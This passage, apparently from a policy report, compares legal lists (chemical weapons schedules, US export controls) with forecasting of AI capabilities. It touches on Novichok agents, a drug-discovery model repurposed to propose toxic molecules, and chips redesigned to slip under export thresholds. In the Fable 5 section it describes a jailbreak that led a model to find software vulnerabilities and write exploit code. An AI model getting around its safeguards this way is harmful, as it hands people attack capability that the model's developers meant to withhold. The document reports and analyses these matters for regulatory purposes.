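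In August 2020 an attacker poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW reported a nerve agent that shared features with several of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of this gap four months earlier. They had found it without secret information, by comparing the list with the published literature on what it was supposed to cover.

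Broad wording worked better than naming individual chemicals, but it still left gaps. Kelle notes that an older Schedule 2 entry for a family of chemicals already covered some of the Novichok agents that the conference added to Schedule 1. That entry did not cover the family to which the Salisbury agent reportedly belonged.

Kelle concludes from the Navalny case that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". He also doubts that the amendment dealt with the main problem, and asks whether it only masked the treaty's compliance problems for a while. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states used the treaty's clarification procedure to question Russia about the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address their questions. In November, 55 states repeated the request. The Convention's strongest tool is a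 challenge inspection, but Kelle doubted that one could establish who was responsible and was certain that it would deepen the political divisions.

Defenders of the Convention can reply that nobody meant the schedules to be complete, and on the question of legality this reply is convincing. Using a Novichok agent as a weapon was illegal before June 2020, and using the agent that poisoned Navalny was illegal even though no schedule included it. Costanzi and Koblentz call the general purpose criterion a pillar of the treaty's resilience, and it is an obvious candidate as a model for AI law.

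Listing the nerve agents earlier would have helped verification mainly by creating a duty to declare them. An undeclared stock or laboratory would then have been a violation in itself, without any need to prove what its owner intended. But a government that denies having a nerve agent is unlikely to declare it because it appears on a schedule. Investigators also did not need the listing to identify the chemicals. *Looking ahead adapting verification* (2024) reports that OPCW-designated laboratories identified the unlisted agents promptly in both 2018 and 2020.

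Regulators like lists partly because, as Kelle points out, the general purpose criterion leaves officials to work out whether somebody intends a particular chemical as a weapon. Even with a list, officials without training in chemistry may be unable to tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family. Software could check this, but member states would first have to agree on which tools to trust.

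Another weakness is that the negotiators drafted most of the text in the 1980s with war between states in mind, whereas the Novichok attacks were attempts to assassinate individuals. The ban covers both, but Kelle urged members to reaffirm that the criterion extends beyond war, because repeated assassinations could weaken the norm against chemical weapons.

### AI and the schedules

The advisers have followed AI for years, and in 2018 they recommended continued assessment. In July 2024 the director-general announced a working group on AI. Its 15 members worked through 2025, and the OPCW published their findings in March 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*.

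The group expects AI to make the gaps in the schedules easier to find. It cites an experiment in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The toxicity was only predicted, and a list of molecules is far from a weapon. But the group also wrote that thousands of potential analogues of known agents may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls. AI tools that plan chemical synthesis could also suggest ways to make known agents without using listed ingredients.

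The group recommended that the OPCW explore AI tools that would map chemicals similar to known agents, look for "blind spots" in verification, and estimate properties such as toxicity and detectability. If the OPCW had done something similar for the Novichoks after 2009, it might have been better able to choose among the conflicting accounts, although predictions would not have shown what the Soviet programme had actually made.

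The report also recommends keeping a list of vendors of AI synthesis-planning tools, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and listing signs of misuse for national authorities to watch for. None of its 16 recommendations is to change the schedules. According to a presentation by the advisory board's secretary and the group's vice-chair (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*), the group considered only science and technology and left political considerations to the director-general and member states.

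Schedules list chemicals, so they cannot address some of the group's concerns. A person might design a molecule with one company's software and have another company's automated laboratory make it, without handling any ingredients or equipment. The group warned that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give only a partial picture, and that signs of misuse may increasingly appear in how people use digital platforms. The general purpose criterion would still cover anyone who made a weapon this way, but adding chemicals to a schedule would not oblige the software vendor to check its customers. The AI Act has a similar gap when it regulates the wrong object.

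If a dangerous chemical is missing from the schedules, a member state would have to propose adding it before it could be listed, and a public entry for an unknown agent would advertise it. That risk kept Western governments quiet about the Novichoks. Listing broad families of chemicals reduces the risk, since an entry covering billions of molecules gives little indication of which ones would work as weapons. But broad entries also invite the objection Russia raised in 2019, that the list includes substances not dangerous enough to belong on it.

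## Export control lists for software, chips and AI models

An export control list names items that a company may not send abroad without a government licence. The lists have covered software, chips and, for four months in 2025, AI models. Governments revise them far more often than members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have revised its schedules. The American list has examples of both errors that a forecaster of legal categories can make: a miss, where the government fails to create a needed category in time, and a false alarm, where it creates one that nobody needed.

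### How a control list works

The Commerce Control List, maintained by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is the main American list for civilian goods with military uses. Every entry has a code such as 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Other letters include D for software and E for technology, which here means the know-how to develop, make or use an item. The entry describes the item in technical terms, usually with thresholds, and gives a reason for control that determines which destinations need a licence. For most entries, the seller's stated purpose matters little, whereas the AI Act's high-risk list depends heavily on the declared purpose.

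Many entries on export control lists come from four international groups in which governments agree on common lists. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. It works by consensus and has no enforcement powers, so each member has to write the agreed entries into its own law.

American law puts unlisted items in a residual class called EAR99, and companies can ship these to most customers without a licence. But several catch-all controls still restrict unlisted items because of their end use or end user. For example, an exporter who knows that a product will go into a missile or a chemical weapon needs a licence for it. The government also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive some or all American goods without a licence. In September 2021 the list included about 420 Chinese organisations, according to *Prepared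 Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (Pelter, 2021), testimony by the official then running the Bureau.

The fastest catch-all is the "is informed" letter, in which Commerce tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It does not publish the letters, which often precede broader public rules (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

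A catch-all control, like the chemical weapons treaty's general purpose criterion, can restrict a product that is not on a list. It is weaker in that it usually binds only exporters who know about the forbidden use or whom the government has told, while the criterion binds everyone from the start. Its reach also depends on the purposes for which a country's law allows export controls. Wolf (2021), a former Commerce official, told a congressional commission that, with rare and modest exceptions, only the United States has broad legal authority to use export controls for more than traditional non-proliferation aims.

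### The 2018 attempt to forecast

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which ordered the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Foundational technologies are already in production, but emerging ones are still in development, so officials had to predict which of them would matter.

The US Commerce Department published a notice in November 2018 asking for advice. The notice listed 45 sample technologies under 14 broad headings, including AI and biotechnology, and drew 246 responses, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The examples under AI included AI chips and tools for making deepfakes.

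By September 2021, the Commerce Department had placed export controls on 37 emerging technologies through four rules, by Pelter's count. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that month that the department had not controlled any foundational technologies.

The figure of 37 overstates what the forecasting exercise achieved. The first of the four rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies Agreed at Wassenaar Arrangement* (2019), put into American law what the Wassenaar members had agreed at their 2018 meeting, before the comment period on the November notice closed. The June 2020 rule covered 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and toxins. Rafaelof found that these items did not appear to be directly related to any of the 14 headings and had come from talks with other governments.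 Only one of the 37 items had much to do with AI, and Commerce controlled it temporarily.

Pelter gave several reasons for the small number. The agencies that fund cutting-edge research, and so know most about it, are often not the ones that run export controls. Officials find it hard to write a clear entry for a technology when nobody knows which line of research will work. The 2018 law also requires them to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would slow the technology's spread.

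The legal test makes a technology easy to list for only a short period. Early on, the technology is too poorly defined to describe precisely. By the time engineers can describe it, foreign firms often make it too, so an American control mostly shifts sales to them. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma in which foreign competition also makes late control harder.

Pelter supported his preference for joint controls with the example of satellites. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial spacecraft as munitions, while other countries licensed them as ordinary dual-use goods. The American share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, and a later government survey estimated lost sales opportunities at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. The fall in market share had other possible causes, including the collapse of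 the telecoms boom, and the survey relied on companies that wanted looser rules. Even so, the case is a reasonable warning that unnecessary controls can be expensive for a country that imposes them alone.

Critics thought Commerce had used difficulty as an excuse. Rafaelof concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". In 2018 Commerce had assigned an advisory committee to identify technologies that might develop over five to ten years, but the committee did not meet under that mandate until May 2020. It had met twice more by June 2021, with no visible result. Commerce's notice on foundational technologies came two years after the law, suggested no particular technologies, and mostly asked the public how to define the term. Export Compliance Daily reported that when commissioners pressed Pelter about the pace, he replied, "I take your criticism to heart," but said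 Commerce would not abandon its work with other governments just to publish controls faster.

Other rules depended on the unfinished list. Foreign investors in companies that make listed technologies must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens deals for security risks. Rafaelof cites an estimate that AI start-ups took in just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. A list that named AI technologies would probably have forced some of those investors to notify the committee. The committee can also act on its own initiative, but it first has to find the deal. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic suits, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors.

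The number of misses depends on which of the 45 technologies needed a control. AI chips are the clearest miss. The government named them in November 2018 and first restricted them by public rule 47 months later, in October 2022, after Chinese companies had been buying the leading chips freely. For most of the others, nobody has shown that leaving them off the control list did any harm. Pelter noted that officials might also conclude that existing controls were enough, and not listing a technology can be the correct decision.

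The forecasters of 2018 did well at identifying broad categories of technology. They named AI chips four years before the chip rule and deepfakes seven months before the release of DeepNude. They were much less able to turn these categories into control list entries that an exporter could apply to a product.

### A one-year holding place

Since 2012, the US Commerce Department has been able to place items in a temporary series called 0Y521 when it wants to control them before deciding where they belong on its control list. A letter for the type of item replaces the Y, so software goes under 0D521.

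An item stays in this temporary classification for one year, while the government is supposed to find it a permanent entry, normally by persuading other countries to control it too. Commerce can extend the classification for a second and third year if the United States has formally proposed a joint control. Any further extension requires the head of the Bureau to decide personally that it serves national security or foreign policy. If Commerce does nothing, the item returns to the unlisted class.

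In January 2020 Commerce used the series to control exports of AI software that analyses satellite and aerial images. The entry covered programs that train a neural network to find objects in such images, but only if they had a graphical interface for picking out examples and several other features. Commerce renewed the classification in January 2021. Rafaelof reports that some law firms took it to be the first "emerging technology" under the 2018 law, though Commerce had not presented it as one when it issued the rule.

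The entry was probably too narrow to stop much, since it described one style of product in a field that was changing quickly. For the same reason, a false alarm would have done little harm. A temporary control worked better for parts used to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. According to Pelter, the United States imposed the control alone while it worked with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, another of the four international groups, and moved the parts to the permanent list in 2018. This procedure suits tritium parts better than AI software because tritium technology changes slowly, few countries make it, and their governments already agreed that it was dangerous.

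A false alarm is easier to correct with a 0Y521 entry than with an AI Act entry. The 0Y521 entry lapses after a year unless officials act, whereas the AI Act entry stays until the Commission shows that it meets the conditions for removal. The expiry date can also cause a miss, if the year runs out before other governments agree.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added an entry for spyware to their control list. Reporters and activists had found that European companies were selling hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents, and Britain proposed a control. The members were responding to documented abuse, so they didn't have to forecast a need, but they had difficulty describing the item.

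The drafters defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or alters a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. They controlled the systems used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled because people with infected phones would otherwise have become exporters whenever they took them abroad.

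Security researchers objected that the definition described their ordinary work. Researchers usually prove that a flaw is real by writing a small program that defeats a protection and makes the target run outside instructions. Explaining this to the foreign company that made the flawed product could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. So could discussing it with a colleague of another nationality in the same office, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Publishing the flaw needed no licence, because published information is exempt. The entry therefore put the heaviest burden on private disclosure, which gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw.

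The European Union adopted the entry at the end of 2014. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a stricter version, with licences for every destination except Canada and a presumption of refusal for tools that use previously unknown flaws. The proposal drew more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. That September Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal risk under the Wassenaar rules. Researchers at the contest win prizes for showing manufacturers flaws in their products.

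Commerce did not adopt its proposal, and in 2016 the United States reopened negotiations with the other members. They did not agree on a full fix until December 2017, a year after their first attempt. The 2017 text exempts technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. It also replaces the vague terms "operation" and "communication with" with "command and control", and excludes ordinary software updates. The US version took effect in March 2022, with a further exception for most legitimate security work.

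The Wassenaar Arrangement's entry on intrusion software rightly covered spyware sellers but also covered security researchers, and the members took four years to separate the two groups. The US Commerce Department's draft rule helped by exposing the problem before anyone in the United States had to comply, while in Europe the broad wording was already law.

It is less clear whether the entry did much against spyware. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted the control. Israel, which is not a member but follows the Wassenaar lists, licensed the exports of NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware was found on the phones of journalists and activists. A listing only requires a company to ask its government for permission to export, which the government can grant. In November 2021 the United States put NSO Group on the Entity List, which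 restricted the company's purchases of American technology.

### Chips built to fit under the line

On 26 August 2022 Commerce told the chip designer Nvidia, in a letter of the kind described above, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. These were the leading chips for training AI models. The public rule followed on 7 October and created entry 3A090, which required a licence only if a chip met two conditions:

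- Its processing score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second condition, on link speed, made technical sense because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The A100, an existing product, had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600, so Commerce had in effect set its thresholds just low enough to cover it.

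By November 2022 Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly modified version of the far more powerful H100, followed in March 2023. Neither needed an export licence, and both kept the processing power of the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

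On 17 October 2023, a year after the first rule, Commerce announced a revision that dropped link speed as a criterion. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. The density test was meant to stop customers from using several small chips to match one large one. A second tier, with lighter conditions, covered weaker chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

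Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, narrowly missing both versions of the lower tier.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule | Under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
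| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 was much slower than the H100 at calculation, but it had faster memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the line, she would control it the next day. The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, when Commerce sent Nvidia another letter covering the H20 and any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, neither of which was a criterion in the list entry. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) also mentions letters to Nvidia that year about exports to China. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences for the H20 after all.

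The October 2022 threshold was an unusual miss, because Commerce had identified the right category and acted while the chips were new, but measured the category by a feature that the manufacturer could cheaply change. The score threshold was harder to escape because a chip that calculates more slowly is worth less to the customers the rule targeted. The AI Act's compute threshold may be similarly hard to escape while training compute closely tracks ability, but easier once developers can get the same ability by other means.

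The 2023 revision's threshold also caught the RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia sold to gamers, which was close to a false alarm. The Commerce Department had provided a lighter procedure for consumer chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a slightly slower card instead. It is difficult to separate gaming chips from AI chips by performance because both do the same arithmetic.

Officials could have predicted the A800 without forecasting AI progress, by asking which of the two conditions a chip designer could more easily avoid meeting. That condition was the link speed. The same check is useful for any category with a numerical threshold, and officials can do it before they publish the rule.

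### Model weights on the list

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule on the spread of AI technology that created, among other things, entry 4E091 for model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

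To keep the entry from becoming outdated, the drafters left out any closed model less powerful than the best model with published weights. They reasoned that a control would achieve nothing if a foreign buyer could download something better. Unlike the AI Act's threshold, the entry would have adjusted automatically, covering fewer models as open models improved.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". The administration saw the entry as a false alarm, but it is hard to judge whether that was right because the entry never bound anyone.

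### The letter to Anthropic

Thirteen months later the same administration restricted two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to two of its models. The rule covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models down for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. According to the policy researchers Graylin and Rosenwasser,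 the letter was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train it.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One was a catch-all control on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied it to all foreigners and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other was the part of the 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Commerce had never finished the list of emerging technologies that Congress asked for, but it used the same law to control two products of one company.

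It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. Control lists are designed for items that move from one country to another, but the weights of Fable 5 stayed on American servers. A foreign user sends a question and gets an answer. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses borders as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

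Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it had written that potential access to technology does not by itself release it. The Harvard essay considers the likely reply that access might eventually give away the technology through distillation, in which a user puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. But a programmer can also reconstruct a program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, from its finished version, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished version as an export of the source code. Rozenshtein sees a stronger argument in the answers themselves, since the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some answers might help to build a cyberweapon. That would justify controlling certain answers, but it would justify banning all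 access only if the model's filters did not work.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law went that far. The withdrawn entry for model weights would not have settled the matter either, because it would have restricted sending the weights abroad or showing them to foreign employees, and ordinary customers never receive the weights. Like the AI Act's list, Commerce's missed dangers that lay in something other than the listed object.

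### Was there a danger?

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Rozenshtein's account of the government's position, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

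Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight older or rival models the company tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If this is correct, China already had everything the control withheld. Under the 2018 law, officials are supposed to consider that sort of fact. The technique was largely to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Security researchers had spent four years persuading the Wassenaar members that such work is mostly defensive.

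Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, though rivals could check it by running the same requests. The result does not settle whether some control was reasonable. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model, so an official could reasonably have worried about what the next jailbreak would expose, even if the first had exposed little. But according to the company, the letter "did not provide specific details" of the concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reasoning.

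The US Commerce Department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

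The quick reversal is consistent with both accounts. The government may have found a real weakness that the filter fixed, or there may have been little to fix and the filter let both sides end the dispute. On the public evidence, the alarm about the jailbreak was probably false. Whether the United States needs a category for models with strong hacking abilities is a separate question. The episode gives some reason to think it does, since officials who want to stop a release within hours and have no suitable control-list entry will stretch whatever powers they have.

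Like the earlier letters to Nvidia, this one took effect immediately. Commerce lifted the requirement after 18 days, during which nobody could use a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and argued that Congress should create a proper framework for such decisions. Anthropic said it accepted a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

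An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which considers it voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know as of mid-October. With no published threshold, a developer without access to the framework cannot work out whether its next model is covered, and outsiders cannot count the category's misses and false alarms because its boundaries are secret.

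## Forecasting when an AI capability will arrive

In 2018 the US Commerce Department correctly named AI chips and deepfakes as technologies to watch, but it gave no dates. A regulator deciding whether to start drafting a new legal category needs a date, or at least the probability that a capability will exist by a given time. Forecasters usually get these estimates by extending a measured trend, asking people for probabilities, or running a market in which people bet on the outcome.

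### Extending a trend

Extrapolation needs something that researchers have measured in the same way for years. For AI agents, systems that take several steps towards a goal with little human direction, the usual measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

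1. METR pays specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, whose slope gives the doubling time.

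A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster at the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

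If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it takes *d* × log2(H/H0) months to grow from H0 to H, where log2(H/H0) is the number of doublings. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, which takes 13 months if *d* is 4 and 23 months if *d* is 7.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, tested 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and found a doubling time of about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with 228 tasks instead of 170, shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on where the trend starts. The last column below applies the formula to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and whose horizon METR put at 320 minutes (5.3 hours). It gives the time from that release until the horizon would reach 40 hours, a working week.

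| Models in the trend | Doubling time (days) | Tenfold rise (months) | From 5.3 to 40 hours (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 21 | 19 |
| Since 2023 | 131 (interval 107–161) | 14 (12–18) | 12 (10–15) |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 10 | 8 |

The rows give June 2027, December 2026 and August 2026 as the dates for a 40-hour horizon. Uncertainty about the starting point affects the forecast even more than uncertainty about the doubling time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, reaching 40 hours would take 16 months from the low end and 7 months from the high end.

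*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move a forecast date by about five months at 131 days per doubling. Changing the tasks affected the trend more than changing the statistics did. METR's new task suite alone cut the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131.

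METR warned in May 2026 that this suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* cites a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. So the suite behind the table cannot show whether any model has reached 40 hours, which the middle row forecasts for December 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

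Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a small improvement lets a model handle that whole range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. The post-2023 trend starts with GPT-4 at about 4 minutes, so part of the measured growth probably comes from this easy stretch, and extending the trend may give dates that are too early.

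A trend may also slow. *METR time horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so nobody can say whether progress in general is exponential. This matters less to a regulator who only wants to know when models will pass one specified test.

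### Asking people

Where nobody has measured a trend, forecasters have to rely on judgement. The organiser first writes a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so that someone can settle it later. "Will an AI system reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025?" is a much better question than "Will AI be good at mathematics soon?", which is too vague to settle. The organiser should also say whether the AI must keep to the contestants' time limit.

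The organiser then recruits specialists in the field, or "superforecasters", who have done well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each gives a probability or, if the question is about timing, a range of dates with probabilities. In some tournaments, participants can read each other's reasons, argue and revise their forecasts. The organiser combines the forecasts, often by taking the median, and scores them once the outcome is clear.

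Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a site that pools forecasts from the public, is an example of forecasting a date. In one copy of the page, the median forecast from 286 people was that an open-source system would win olympiad gold on 12 June 2026. They gave a 25% chance of this happening before 14 March 2025 and a 25% chance of it happening after 27 June 2028. A regulator should ask for the whole range, because a law that takes two years to write may have to be ready by the early date.

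### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 45 cents, somebody who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to make 15 cents on each one, so they buy, which pushes the price up. People who think the chance is below 45% sell, which pushes it down. The price settles roughly where buying and selling balance, and one can read it as a probability.

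Prediction markets react to news quickly and reward people for using what they know. They work less well for distant events, because a contract that pays out in eight years ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere, and a market with few traders may have an unreliable price. They also need questions as precise as those in a forecasting tournament. Some sites, such as Manifold, use play money, which weakens the incentive but avoids gambling law.

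### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. On Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% in a copy of the page made no earlier than September 2024. The Brier scores are:

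- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84
- the market: (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30

The market had much later evidence, so these numbers do not show that markets forecast better than experts. If no AI had reached gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the market 0.20. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gets the best expected score by saying 30%.

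*Foresight Arena* (2026) cites a benchmark of general forecasting questions on which superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public about 0.121, and leading language models of 2024 between 0.122 and 0.136.

A forecaster's good average score can still mislead a regulator. On questions about dramatic events, most of which never happen, a forecaster who always answers "almost certainly not" will score very well but miss every event that does happen.

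### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest to predict scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition math problems) and MMLU (an exam covering many subjects). The actual scores fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, and forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up. Reviews of the contest differ on who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters missed by the widest margins, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts did.

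A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

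| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less wrong. Four outcomes are a small sample, and the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models produced all of them, so it would be fairer to count this as one large mistake than as four.

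Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. But individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend, and even the medians did not beat the trend formula. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suits simple formulas. Still, a forecast that departs from a measured trend should have a specific reason.

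The institute's next study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, covered harm as well as ability. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios in which language models had gained some new ability. According to the abstract, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% under certain conditions, such as AI matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

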